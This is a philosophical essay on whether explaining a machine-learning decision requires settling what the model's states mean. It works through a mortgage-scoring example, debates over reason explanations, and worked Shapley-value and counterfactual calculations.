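# Does explaining a machine learning model require settling what its states mean?

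## What is being explained, and what does it mean for a state to have content?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research programme that tries to explain AI systems' decisions in terms people can understand. The need arises mostly with neural networks, which work through a great deal of arithmetic that no programmer specified step by step and nobody can follow by reading it. Most work in the field is technical, but the field also raises the philosophical question of whether explaining such a system requires settling what its internal states and outputs mean. The philosophers of language Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever put that question at the centre of their book *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) and introduce it with the example of a loan applicant.

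Lucie applies for a mortgage and the bank turns her down. SmartCredit, a neural network that assesses the bank's applicants, has given her a score of 550, which the bank takes to mean that she is a high credit risk. Lucie wants to know what the score means, what makes it mean that, and which other meaningful considerations led to it, such as a missed payment or her short time in her present job.

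Engineers build a network like SmartCredit from old cases, without writing down a rule for judging credit. They turn each past applicant's file into a row of numbers (income, debts, years at one address) and pair it with the credit assessment a person made. The network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and sends the output to the next layer, until the final unit produces a score. The weights start out random, so the early scores are useless. A training program then compares the scores with the human assessments, typically by adding up the squared differences over all the old files, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces this total. After many rounds, the scores come close to the old assessments, and the bank can use the network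 on new applicants.

Suppose the bank now gives Lucie a printout of all the weights. With patience she could recompute her 550 exactly, but Cappelen and Dever argue that this would answer none of her questions. The printout is a list of numbers to multiply and add, with no reference to credit or risk, so she cannot learn from it what the 550 means or what makes it mean that. She also couldn't learn what considerations led to the score. She could discover that some unit deep in the network took the value 0.83 and that this moved the result by a certain amount, but not whether the value had anything to do with missed payments. Input labels such as "income" would help her a little, but the bank's staff wrote them, they are not part of the weights, and the later layers have none.

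In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers describes the same gap in general terms, starting from a thought experiment that David Lewis published in 1974. Someone knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and nothing else about him, and has to work out from this what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. With an AI system, researchers have to work out what the system represents from the computational facts (its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history) and any relevant facts about its surroundings. They are far better placed than they would be with Karl because they can know the computation almost completely, but they still have to get from that knowledge to what the system represents, which Chalmers expects to take decades.

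### Content, vehicle and error

The *content* of a state or an output is what it is about and how it represents that thing. Cappelen and Dever contrast a sock with a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. The sock is not about anything and can't be true or false, whereas the sentence is about a tower in Paris and is true or false depending on the facts about the tower. Likewise, if the bank interprets its own software correctly, the 550 is about Lucie, and its content is that she is a high credit risk, which is true or false depending on the facts about her.

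Knowing a state's topic is not enough to know its content. In Chalmers's example, the concepts of killing and of humans could both be active in a system whether it represents an order to kill humans or an order not to. Even the full content doesn't determine whether the system represents it as a fact or has it as a goal. A system that represents, as a fact, that lenders often refuse members of some demographic group is very different from one that aims at this outcome. On Chalmers's view, describing a system in these terms doesn't presuppose that it has a mind. A thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal, though few people would credit it with beliefs. One can therefore ask what SmartCredit's states are about without settling whether machines have minds.

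A *vehicle* is the physical or computational item that carries a content. The printed figure "550" is a vehicle, and so is an activation pattern inside the network, which is the set of values its units take for a particular applicant. Different vehicles can carry the same content. Instead of printing the figure, the bank could have programmed a red light to come on at the clerk's desk or sent Lucie a letter with the bad news.

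A representation's vehicle is easily confused with its content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers who study the insides of networks use the word "feature" for both. Sometimes a feature is a component of the model, such as a single unit or a particular combination of activations across many units. At other times it is a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Using one word for both hides the difference between two research questions. The first is what contents a language model represents, such as facts about causes and effects in the world, or only patterns in how words follow one another. The second is where in the model a given content is represented, and in what form. Vehicles cause the model's output, since a weight can multiply an activation value but not the credit risk that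 the value represents. On Williams and colleagues' account, content lets us understand the resulting chain of causes as a way of performing a task.

*Misrepresentation* occurs when a vehicle has content that is false of the world. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) gives the example of someone who sees a piece of rope, which triggers their representation of a snake. The representation is wrong about the rope because it still means *snake*. If it meant only "whatever triggers this representation", it would apply to the rope and there would be no mistake.

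In the same way, the 550 misrepresents Lucie if she is not a high credit risk. (Her repaying a loan in full would not by itself prove this, since high-risk borrowers often repay.) The score can be wrong even if the network did all its arithmetic correctly. Cappelen and Dever therefore observe that anyone who calls an output a misclassification already assumes that it has content.

Much writing on machine learning uses the word "representation" in a looser sense that does not allow for such mistakes. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, describes this usage as the least demanding of three. In this sense, a state represents anything it carries information about, meaning anything it statistically depends on. Activity in a hidden layer then represents the network's input, and a person's heart rate represents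 their level of excitement. Baker and colleagues see nothing wrong with this for many purposes, because it lets engineers compare the mathematical properties of internal states without arguing over which of them are "really" representations. They illustrate its drawback with a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first the wearer reaches to the left for things that are on the right, and the natural diagnosis is that the visual system is misrepresenting where things are. The loose standard does not count this as an error, because the wearer's visual states carry just as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

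The loose usage also doesn't assign a state one definite content. Baker and colleagues discuss certain cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. The firing of such a cell correlates with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects and with a small element of some texture, so in the loose sense it represents all three. If an engineer found that some activation in SmartCredit rises with the number of missed payments, she would have found information in this sense. She would not yet have shown that the activation means *missed payments* and could misrepresent them. The stricter usages in the review require more than correlation. The information must also be useful for the system's goals, or be in a form from which the system could extract it, or actually be used by the system.

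*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adopts a strict standard from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A vehicle represents a property during a task if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the vehicle could misrepresent the property. The paper applies these conditions to a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and apes. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the relation within each pair, sameness or difference, is the same for both. A simple procedure would compute a value for each pair, 1 if its members match and 0 if they differ, and then check whether the two values are equal. Suppose one pair consists of two smiling faces, so its value should be 1, but an experimenter changes the value to 0. The value now misrepresents the faces, and this makes the final answer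 wrong.

Neural networks can learn this task, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues showed in 2024 that one trained network implements the simple procedure, though the match appears only after a mathematical rotation of the activations in one of its layers. Now suppose a network implements the procedure almost perfectly, but some mismatched pair puts it in the state it normally enters for matching pairs, and it gives the wrong answer. We can say that the network misrepresented the pair as matching, and that this helps explain the error, only if we compare the network with the simple procedure. A more complicated procedure that includes the exception would describe the same network exactly, and by that standard the network made no error. Calling this misrepresentation therefore requires a reason to prefer the simpler, slightly inaccurate description. The paper offers two possible reasons. The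 larger system around the network treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it, and simpler descriptions may better predict what the network will do next.

### What a state means and what makes it mean that

Lucie's question about what the 550 means is *semantic*, and her question about what makes it mean that is *metasemantic*. Metasemantics is the theory of what makes a state or expression have the content it has. In Chalmers's example, it is a semantic fact that "+" means addition, and the metasemantic explanation might be that a community uses it in a certain way.

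The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) illustrates the difference with an anthropologist who studies the table manners of a distant community. The anthropologist can record which actions at table count as polite and which as rude, but can also ask what makes these people subject to these rules rather than others. A complete list of the rules would not answer the second question. The entry quotes Lewis's view that "only confusion comes of mixing these two topics". They do constrain each other, since a metasemantic theory has to assign expressions the meanings they actually have. Still, people can have a semantic answer without a metasemantic one. Nearly everyone who can add knows what "plus" means without knowing what gives the word that meaning.

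Lucie and the bank might similarly agree that the 550 means she is a high credit risk but disagree about why it means that. The number might get its meaning from the human assessments used in training, from the bank's practice of using it to make lending decisions, or from the part it plays inside the network. Cappelen and Dever are externalists, meaning they think content depends partly on things outside the system, such as its history, environment and users.

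### Who the explanation is for, and what form it takes

Lucie, a customer, and the engineer who maintains SmartCredit may be equally puzzled by the 550, but the engineer would accept an explanation that Lucie could not understand. Chalmers uses this difference in audience to distinguish explainability from interpretability. Explainability, the concern of XAI, is explanation for ordinary people, especially those who use a system or are affected by its decisions, and it usually avoids technical terms. Interpretability is explanation for researchers, who want to know how a model works and may accept a highly technical answer. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, is the search for the causal mechanisms inside a network that produce its behaviour.

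Others use the terms differently. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) asked 15 practitioners about them. Seven said they were interchangeable, although ten of the 15 connected interpretability with understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. Williams and colleagues treat the terms as synonyms but keep the distinction between explaining to non-specialists and explaining to theorists. In a draft on AI risk by NIST, the American standards agency (2021), explainability concerns whether people can easily understand how a model operates, and interpretability concerns whether they can use its output to make a meaningful decision. This nearly swaps Chalmers's two audiences. The division by audience is the one that matters for Lucie, because an explanation can satisfy the engineer without helping her.

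Explanations also differ in form. Some cite rules or similar past cases, but four kinds matter most here:

- Feature attribution, in the definition of *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), splits a single output into a contribution from each input: so many points of the 550 for Lucie's debts, so many for her income.
- A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the input that would have changed the output, ideally the smallest one, as *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) puts it: with slightly lower debts, Lucie would have got her mortgage.
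- An explanation by internal mechanism describes components inside the network and, in the account of *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), connects them into a circuit that performs the task.
- A model's own stated reasons, or self-explanations in the vocabulary of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), are what it writes when someone prompts it to explain its own prediction.

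SmartCredit outputs only a number, so Lucie cannot ask it to explain that number. If the bank had used a language model, she could have asked and would have got a fluent paragraph.

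## What does the objection claim, and does its argument hold?

Cappelen and Dever close *Making AI Intelligible* with an objection to the XAI programme. XAI researchers try to recover the reasons behind a system's decision, but reasons are about something, and so is the decision. Explainability therefore requires, in the book's phrase, "a procedure for determining specific contents". The argument takes up a few pages of prose and comes down to five steps:

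1. To explain a decision is to give the reasons for it.
2. Reasons have content. "She missed a payment in March" is about Lucie and is true or false of her.
3. Reasons are always reasons for something in particular, here the verdict on Lucie, and the verdict has content too.
4. An explanation of a decision therefore connects the content of the verdict with the contents of the reasons.
5. So nobody can explain a system's decisions without a procedure for determining which specific contents its outputs and its reasons have.

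The conclusion is a version of the *precondition claim*, which holds that we must determine the specific contents of a model's states before we can explain its behaviour.

Step 3 is easy to overlook because Lucie's bank has already decided how to read her score. But SmartCredit learned by matching human assessments, so the 550 might mean that she is a high credit risk, or only that the bank's old assessors would have called her one. If the assessors distrusted anyone who had just changed jobs, that is an excellent reason to think they would have called Lucie a high risk, but a poor reason to think she is one. An engineer who has not chosen between these readings can't tell whether such a pattern is a good reason for the score or a prejudice in the old assessments.

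Step 5 doesn't follow from the earlier steps. They imply that verdicts and reasons have contents, and perhaps that an explainer must know them, but people often know what something means without having a method for working it out. When a loan officer tells Lucie that he turned her down because of her debts, she understands him at once. Cappelen and Dever must also assume that this ordinary understanding doesn't extend to AI systems, and how plausible that is depends on the case. Nikhil Mahant, reviewing *Making AI Intelligible* for *Philosophical Quarterly*, describes its essential premise as the observation that AI-generated text seems to have the same content as the corresponding human text. If we can trust that appearance, we can start to explain a language model's sentence by taking it to mean what it seems to mean, and ask later how it came to mean that. But an activation of 0.83 in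 the middle of SmartCredit doesn't seem to mean anything, so an explainer who wants contents there does need a method for finding them.

### From "requires" to "is"

In *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?*, a review of the book, Mścisławski (2022) reports the objection in stronger words: "very explainability is also a process of determining specific content". Taken literally, this is the *identity claim*, that producing an explanation is itself determining specific contents. Cappelen and Dever's own wording doesn't commit them to the identity claim, and it doesn't follow from the precondition claim. One activity can require another without being the same activity, as major surgery requires giving an anaesthetic.

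Even if the bank's engineers knew what every state of SmartCredit means, they would still not know why Lucie got 550. They would know that the 550 means she is a high credit risk, that one activation means she has missed a payment, and that another means she is new in her job. But the later layers might multiply the missed-payment activation by a weight close to zero, so that the score was due entirely to her new job. To find out, the engineers would have to trace or test which states affected the score. Since they can finish determining what the states mean before they have explained anything, the two activities are different.

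Even a dictionary with the causes traced might not help Lucie. In a later chapter, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever consider the possibility that AI systems have contents unlike human ones, and Eklund discusses it in response to their work. If some activation in SmartCredit had such a content, a theorist might identify it in technical terms, but the bank would still have nothing it could put in a letter to her.

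Mścisławski's sentence can also be read more mildly, as saying that determining contents is one part of explaining, which is close to the precondition claim. The two claims are easy to confuse because "determine" can mean finding something out, as a chemist determines a boiling point, or settling it, as a parliament determines a speed limit. The five steps need only the first sense. The identity claim becomes more tempting if the way explainers explain a state settles what it means, but that would need a separate argument. Mścisławski complains that the book never defines content, and a definition would have helped here because it might have shown whether there is a fact about content to find out.

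### What the output means and what the reasons mean

Step 5 covers the contents of both outputs and reasons, but Cappelen and Dever have a proposal only for outputs. Their externalist theory is meant to explain what Lucie's score of 550 means. They acknowledge that they have no procedure for getting a justification out of SmartCredit. Lucie might therefore learn what her score means and why it means that, but not which considerations led to it. This gap doesn't refute the objection, since a critic can notice that something is missing without being able to supply it. However, accepting their theory would leave XAI without a large part of what they say it needs.

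The evidence about the two sets of contents is also very different. Assessors produced the training scores and clerks act on new ones like the 550, but nobody outside the network uses the activation of 0.83. The entries in Lucie's file fall somewhere between these two cases. An XAI method can use the bank's labels for them and report that the "missed payments" column lowered her score, but the label doesn't settle what the network's later states represent.

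Even the contents of outputs are in dispute. *ChatGPT Does Not Mean Anything, Yet* (2024) starts from Cappelen and Dever's own principle, adapted from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, that the right interpretation of an AI system's outputs maximises the interpreter's knowledge. It takes GPT-4 as its main example and concludes that, on this principle, the outputs of large language models do not currently mean anything. If so, the precondition claim would rule out any explanation of what GPT-4 writes, although an engineer could still investigate why it produced one word rather than another. Anyone who finds this absurd has to reject the principle or its application to GPT-4, or restrict the precondition claim to explanations that give reasons.

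### Does explaining a decision mean giving reasons?

Whether that restriction is needed depends on step 1. Philosophers of action distinguish several senses of "reason". Suppose a human loan officer refuses Lucie late on a Friday. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts for or against refusing her, such as the size of her debts, whether or not anyone has noticed it. A *motivating reason* is a consideration the officer acted on in refusing her. It can be false, for instance if he mixed her up with another customer who had missed a payment. An *explanatory reason* is anything that explains why he refused her. His mistaken belief about the payment is one, but his exhaustion might be another, even though he did not think "I am tired, so I should refuse her."

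If step 1 is about explanatory reasons, it is true but trivial, and step 2 fails. A man's exhaustion can explain his refusal even though exhaustion isn't about anything. The explainer's sentence "he was exhausted" has content, but she can use the exhaustion to explain the refusal without working out what the exhaustion means. Likewise, an engineer can trace a strange score to a corrupted weight without working out what the weight means.

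Normative reasons don't support step 1 either. Lucie's debts might fully justify the refusal even if the officer never looked at them, but then they wouldn't explain it. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, distinguish two questions that people affected by a decision ask, how the system produced the outcome and why the outcome is right. The bank could answer the second question by pointing to Lucie's debts and its lending policy, without knowing what went on inside SmartCredit.

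The remaining kind, motivating reasons, do seem to involve content, since an officer who acts on a consideration has to represent it somehow. But if step 1 is about motivating reasons, it is false as a general claim, because the officer's exhaustion could explain the refusal without being a consideration he acted on. The argument still supports a narrower claim about *reason explanations*, which give the considerations in light of which someone said or did something. Whoever wants a reason explanation of a decision needs the contents of the decision and of those considerations. Lucie wants one when she asks about the considerations behind her score, but an engineer looking for a fault may want something else.

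Step 2 faces an objection even for motivating reasons. On a view called anti-psychologism, these reasons are facts or propositions, not mental states. The officer's reason is then the missed payment itself, or the proposition that Lucie missed it, rather than his belief that she did. A missed payment is an event in a bank account and has no content. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge in footnotes that there are different kinds of reasons and that philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a reason is.

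The objection does not remove the need for content, although the content may belong to the agent's grasp of the reason and not to the reason itself. If reasons are propositions, they are themselves contents, and the explainer still has to say which ones. If reasons are facts, something must make a particular fact the officer's reason, unlike the many facts he ignored. The obvious candidate is that he took it into account, which requires a state that represents it. The case of mistaken identity supports the same conclusion, because Lucie had missed no payment and there was no such fact for him to act on.

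Some philosophers reject anti-psychologism altogether. Freitag argues in *Reasons and 'because'* that "because p" has two uses. In the explanatory use, the speaker cites an alleged fact as the explanation. In the reason-giving use, she expresses her own belief that p, and that belief is her reason. The distinction matters for XAI because its tools often produce sentences of this form. "Refused because of missed payments" can be true in the explanatory use as long as the entry in Lucie's file made the difference. In the reason-giving use, someone would have to be expressing a belief, and it isn't obvious that SmartCredit has one.

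### Can XAI methods give a system's reasons?

Some philosophers think that XAI already gives reason explanations. Zerilli (2022) defends this view in the most detail in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, relying on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of how we predict behaviour. We can predict what a thing will do from the laws of physics, or from what its parts are designed to do. Or we can take the *intentional stance*, treating the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and asking what it ought to do given these. Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. Predicting its next move from its circuits, or from millions of lines of code, would take a huge amount of work. An opponent who assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win can rank the 20 or 30 legal moves and expect one of the best few.

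Zerilli takes the same stance towards a neural network that scores prisoners for parole from 80 variables. The entries in a prisoner's file play the role of beliefs about that prisoner. The generalisations the network learned in training play the role of background beliefs, such as that a sufficiently serious offence by someone over a certain age means high risk. If the thresholds are 8 out of 10 for seriousness and 21 for age, we can predict that the network will score a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 as low risk. Zerilli concedes that the network's desires are much duller than its beliefs, since all it "wants" is to assign scores. He claims only that something in our account of the network plays the role that beliefs play in our account of a person, not that the network literally has beliefs.

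On this view, existing XAI tools can uncover a system's reasons. One of them, LIME, explains a single output by building a simpler model that imitates the original on similar inputs. When researchers applied LIME to a network that distinguished wolves from huskies, they found that the network relied on snow in the background, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs in its training data. Zerilli interprets this as a reason, in that the network believed that snow indicates a wolf and concluded from the snow in the picture that the animal was a wolf. It is a bad reason, and once we know it, we can dismiss the classification as unjustified.

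Zerilli requires such an explanation to be short enough for the affected person to understand and to let us predict what the system will do with other inputs. He doesn't require it to match the network's internal workings, because we don't require this of people either. A council that bans tall buildings gives the two or three considerations that mattered to the majority, and it isn't expected to provide brain scans of its members. Human brains are as hard to follow as neural networks, so a machine doing an official's job should, other things being equal, meet the same standard of explanation as the official.

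Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, names Baum and colleagues as further defenders of the view that XAI can give reasons. They use a looser, functional notion of a motivating reason, on which a piece of information is a system's reason if it plays a suitable part in producing the output, whether or not the system is aware of anything. Reasons in this sense would help a loan officer who wants to approve Lucie when SmartCredit recommends refusal. Suppose the bank tells him that she would have passed if her parents had given her the deposit instead of lending it. He can't tell from this counterfactual whether the loan counted against her as another debt or merely stopped the deposit from counting in her favour, and he might accept one and reject the other. An explanation that listed the system's reasons, with the role and weight of each, would let him see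 where he disagrees.

Graff argues that neither of the two main families of theories about motivating reasons lets us attribute such reasons to these systems. On causal or dispositional theories, motivating reasons depend on states that cause the action or dispose the agent towards it. But the agent must also take the consideration to count in favour of the action, and Graff finds it unclear how a black-box model's states could ground that attitude. A negative weight on debts makes debts affect Lucie's score, but this doesn't show that the model takes debts to count against her, just as a hill's slope affects where a ball rolls without the ball taking anything to favour rolling left.

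According to interpretative theories, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Whoever gives the explanation should be able to answer further questions about why the reason matters, and the answers must be accurate. Asked why a new job should count against an applicant, a loan officer can reply that new employees are often the first to go and that the bank wants steady repayment. It is harder to say why, from the wolf classifier's perspective, snow should favour "wolf". The wolves in its training photographs usually stood in snow, but that explains only where the association came from. Zerilli could answer that an agent who had seen only those photographs would find the inference sensible. But Graff also requires the decision-maker to have concerns and beliefs that we can recognise, and we find little of that kind in a network whose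 only goal is to sort pictures. Graff would describe the output of XAI methods as causal explanations, and warns that talk of reasons may raise false expectations and lead people to rely on systems too much. In the doctoral dissertation *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), Graff also denies that current AI systems have moral reasons, because they don't share the human way of life in which such reasons have their place.

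Others attack the comparison with human officials. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that giving a reason regulates what a person does afterwards. An officer who tells Lucie that her debts were the problem puts herself under some pressure to treat the next applicant with similar debts the same way, but SmartCredit is under no such pressure when an XAI tool prints the same sentence. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people have moral grounds to want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. She writes, in a passage quoted by the blogger Stephen Downes, that asking for reasons treats the source of a decision "as a rational being". Downes replies that humans don't work that way either.

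Part of this dispute is about the word "reason", since Zerilli doesn't claim that networks have literal beliefs. But Zerilli and Graff also disagree about how much successful prediction shows, and on this Graff has the better case, at least for simple classifiers. "The network believes that snow indicates a wolf" predicts the next classification well, but so does "snow in the picture raises the wolf score", which attributes no belief. Zerilli's argument has a bigger problem with its own example of a parole model that never receives information about race. The model's scores may still follow race closely, because criminal history and age correlate with race. Zerilli grants that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading, but thinks it would be valuable if it predicted the scores. However, the explanation would be wrong about which considerations the system used. Language models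 are a harder case for Graff, since they can answer one normative question after another, though their answers have not yet been shown to be accurate.

Neither side needs step 1 in its general form. Graff holds that XAI can explain outputs causally without giving reasons. Zerilli allows that an explanation that doesn't mention beliefs can be good enough to assess a decision if it is brief and predicts well. Cappelen and Dever could still use Graff's conclusion as evidence that XAI does not give Lucie what she asked for. But if Graff is right, determining contents would not give her what she asked for either. A thermostat can represent that the room is at 60 degrees without having reasons for anything, and a fully interpreted SmartCredit might also lack reasons.

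### Is the precondition claim circular?

Zerilli's approach raises a further problem for the word "first" in the precondition claim. He attributes beliefs to a network because this helps us predict and interpret its behaviour. If we assign contents in order to explain what a system does, we can hardly need them before we start. Theorists who are more realist about representation also connect content with explanation. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, hold that a good metasemantics for neural networks must allow representations to explain what we posit them to explain. Such a theory has to separate content from mere correlation, account for errors, identify the vehicles of content, and let us predict the effects of intervening on them.

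Much of the apparent circle disappears once we separate the order in which people find things out from the order in which those things depend on one another. A doctor infers an infection from a fever, although the fever depends on the infection. Similarly, an engineer may notice a puzzling pattern in SmartCredit's scores, guess that some activation represents missed payments, and keep the guess because it makes sense of the pattern. She discovers the content through the explanation, but it can still be true that the explanation is correct only if the activation has that content. The precondition claim is therefore defensible as a claim about dependence, but much less plausible as a claim about the order of inquiry, because people often work out meaning and explanation together. Those who decipher an unknown script, for example, usually correct their guesses about what the signs mean in the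 light of their guesses about why the scribe wrote them, and vice versa.

An explanation can still be empty if the output it explains is also the only evidence for the content it attributes to the model. "SmartCredit gave Lucie 550 because it took her to be a high risk" explains nothing if the 550 is our only evidence that SmartCredit made that assessment. The engineer avoids this by testing her guess on cases other than those that suggested it. She can predict the scores of new applicants, as Zerilli requires, or change the activation and check whether the score moves as it should if the activation represents missed payments.

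Separating the two orders doesn't help if content depends on explanation. On Dennett's view, as Zerilli presents it, we can say that a system has certain beliefs if treating it as having them lets us predict it more efficiently than studying its design would. The explanation then has no further fact about content to depend on, so the precondition claim is doubtful even as a claim about dependence. Cappelen and Dever's own theory is closer to this view than you would expect from their objection, because on their theory the interpreter's knowledge can help to determine what an output means. But that knowledge can be about Lucie and her finances. The bank could learn from the network's output of 550 that she is a high credit risk without learning anything about why the network produced it, so on their theory an output can have its content before anyone has explained it.

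## Can a decision be explained without saying what the model's states mean?

On Cappelen and Dever's theory, an output can have content before anyone has explained it. It also seems possible to explain an output without first settling its content, since many XAI methods assign no meaning to anything inside the network. They treat SmartCredit as a function from inputs to a score, and engineers use them without asking what an activation of 0.83 stands for. A more radical proposal assigns no meaning to the score either, and treats Lucie's 550 only as evidence about her, as a falling barometer is evidence of rain.

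### Dividing a score among its inputs

The best-known attribution methods borrow a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for players who earn a sum together and have to share it. Suppose the players join the group one at a time. Each gets the amount by which the total changes on their arrival, averaged over every order in which they could have arrived. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made the inputs of a model the players and its output the sum to be shared. The contribution of input *i* is then

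$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* are present. The bracket is the change in output when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

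The formula doesn't define what it means for an input to be absent, and a network cannot run on an incomplete application form. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes one simple solution, which is to fill the gaps with values from a baseline, such as another applicant.

Suppose the bank uses a toy model that subtracts each applicant's debt from her income, both in thousands, and approves anyone who scores at least 15. Lucie has an income of 30 and a debt of 20, so she scores 10 and the bank refuses her. The baseline applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 10, and scores 30. Lucie's score differs from the baseline by −20, and the method has to divide that difference between her income and her debt.

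Adding Lucie's income before her debt lowers the score from 30 to 20, which is the model's score for her income combined with the baseline applicant's debt. Adding her income after her debt lowers the score from 20 to 10. Income therefore gets −10, and the same calculation gives −10 to debt. The bank could write to Lucie that her income and her debts counted against her equally.

Now suppose the bank's database holds income and disposable income (income minus debt) instead of income and debt. The model can use disposable income directly, and every applicant gets the same score and decision as before. Lucie has an income of 30 and a disposable income of 10, and the baseline applicant has 40 and 30. Swapping in Lucie's income changes nothing, whether it is swapped in first or second, while swapping in her disposable income lowers the score by 20. Income therefore gets 0 and disposable income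 gets −20, so the bank could tell Lucie that her income made no difference.

| Values taken from Lucie's row | Score with income and debt as inputs | Score with income and disposable income as inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Income only | 20 | 30 |
| The other input only | 20 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

The results differ because the method tests different imaginary applicants. When debt is an input, the method combines Lucie's income of 30 with the baseline applicant's debt of 10. When disposable income is an input instead, the method combines her income of 30 with the baseline applicant's disposable income of 30, which describes someone with no debt.

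Both attributions are correct. The −10 is income's effect when debt is held fixed, and the 0 is its effect when disposable income is held fixed. They contradict each other only if the explanation leaves out what is held fixed, as a short letter to a customer probably would.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing up an output has three attractive properties: the contributions add up to the output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. But the proof holds for a given way of presenting the inputs, so it doesn't help the bank choose between debt and disposable income. Some of the other proposed requirements don't help either. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists the natural condition that an input the model never uses should get zero. The model uses income in one version of Lucie's file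 but not in the other, so the condition requires a zero for income in only one of them.

Some recodings, such as converting debts from pounds to dollars, don't change the attributions if the model is adjusted to match. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) shows a stronger result for a related measure, which divides the variance of a model's output over a whole population among the inputs. That measure's values stay the same under any reversible recoding of each input by itself. Lucie's figures change because disposable income combines two of the original inputs.

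The choice of baseline also matters. If the bank had compared Lucie with someone who also earns 30 but owes nothing, the baseline score would still be 30, but her debt would get the whole −20 and her income nothing. Methods that rely on other assumptions add further disagreement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings of the inputs). The paper concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that anyone who publishes an attribution should publish its assumptions too.

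One defence of the −10 and −10 depends on what the columns stand for. It says that income and debt are the natural inputs and disposable income is an artificial mixture, which may be right. A person can get a raise or pay off a debt, but disposable income changes only when income or debt does. The arithmetic alone doesn't make income and debt more basic, since debt could equally be defined as income minus disposable income.

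In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) found similar effects in real data. They kept a trained classifier fixed and replaced people's exact ages with age ranges. For one person in a set of American income records, using 12 age ranges moved age from the most important input to the fifth, although the prediction stayed the same. Merging white and black people, or white and Asian people, into one category could reduce the importance of race almost to zero. They warn that a lender could use such choices to hide its model's reliance on age or race.

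Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, repeated the test with a control that Hwang and colleagues had not used. The software estimates Shapley values from random samples, so the values vary slightly between runs. Patel called a change large only if it exceeded 95 per cent of these random variations. Grouping ages into ranges changed the predicted class for at most 5.8 per cent of the 120 people in the sample. However, between 45 and 94 per cent of them, depending on the ranges, kept the same predicted class but had a large change in the attribution to age. The ranking of the inputs hardly changed, so the sharp drops that Hwang and colleagues report may not be typical.

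Patel also proved that using age ranges in this way is equivalent to giving the unchanged model different ages. With three wide ranges, for example, the model treats everyone under 41 as if they were 29. Some of the change in the attributions therefore reflects a change in the model's inputs. That can't explain the change in the toy example, where disposable income and income together contain the same information as debt and income.

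### Finding what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation doesn't divide up a score. It describes an altered application that would have succeeded. The proposal comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which introduces the idea with a principle about belief: if *q* were false, the believer would not believe *p*. The formal definition then drops belief altogether. It says only that the model returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another score if these had been different and all the other variables had stayed the same. A computer can look for a suitable alternative by solving

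$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

In this formula, *x* is Lucie's row of inputs, *x′* is an altered row, *f* is the model and *y′* is the score she wants. The squared term penalises altered rows that miss this score, and the distance *d* penalises rows that are far from Lucie's. In practice, the program keeps raising λ, which increases the penalty for a miss, until the altered row's score is close enough to *y′*.

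In the toy example, the desired score is 15. Lucie would reach it with 5 more income or 5 less debt, and both statements remain true if the database records disposable income instead of debt. An applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 20 appears in the new database with an income of 35 and a disposable income of 15, and the bank approves her in either case. Likewise, an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 15 appears with an income of 30 and a disposable income of 15. A counterfactual that describes the whole alternative applicant is a claim about how the bank would treat a certain kind of person, and that treatment doesn't depend on how the bank stores her file.

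The translation requires some care with the phrase "and all the other variables had stayed the same". If disposable income is an input, raising income by 5 while everything else stays the same leaves Lucie's score at 10. To describe a raise, the bank has to change both the income and disposable income columns.

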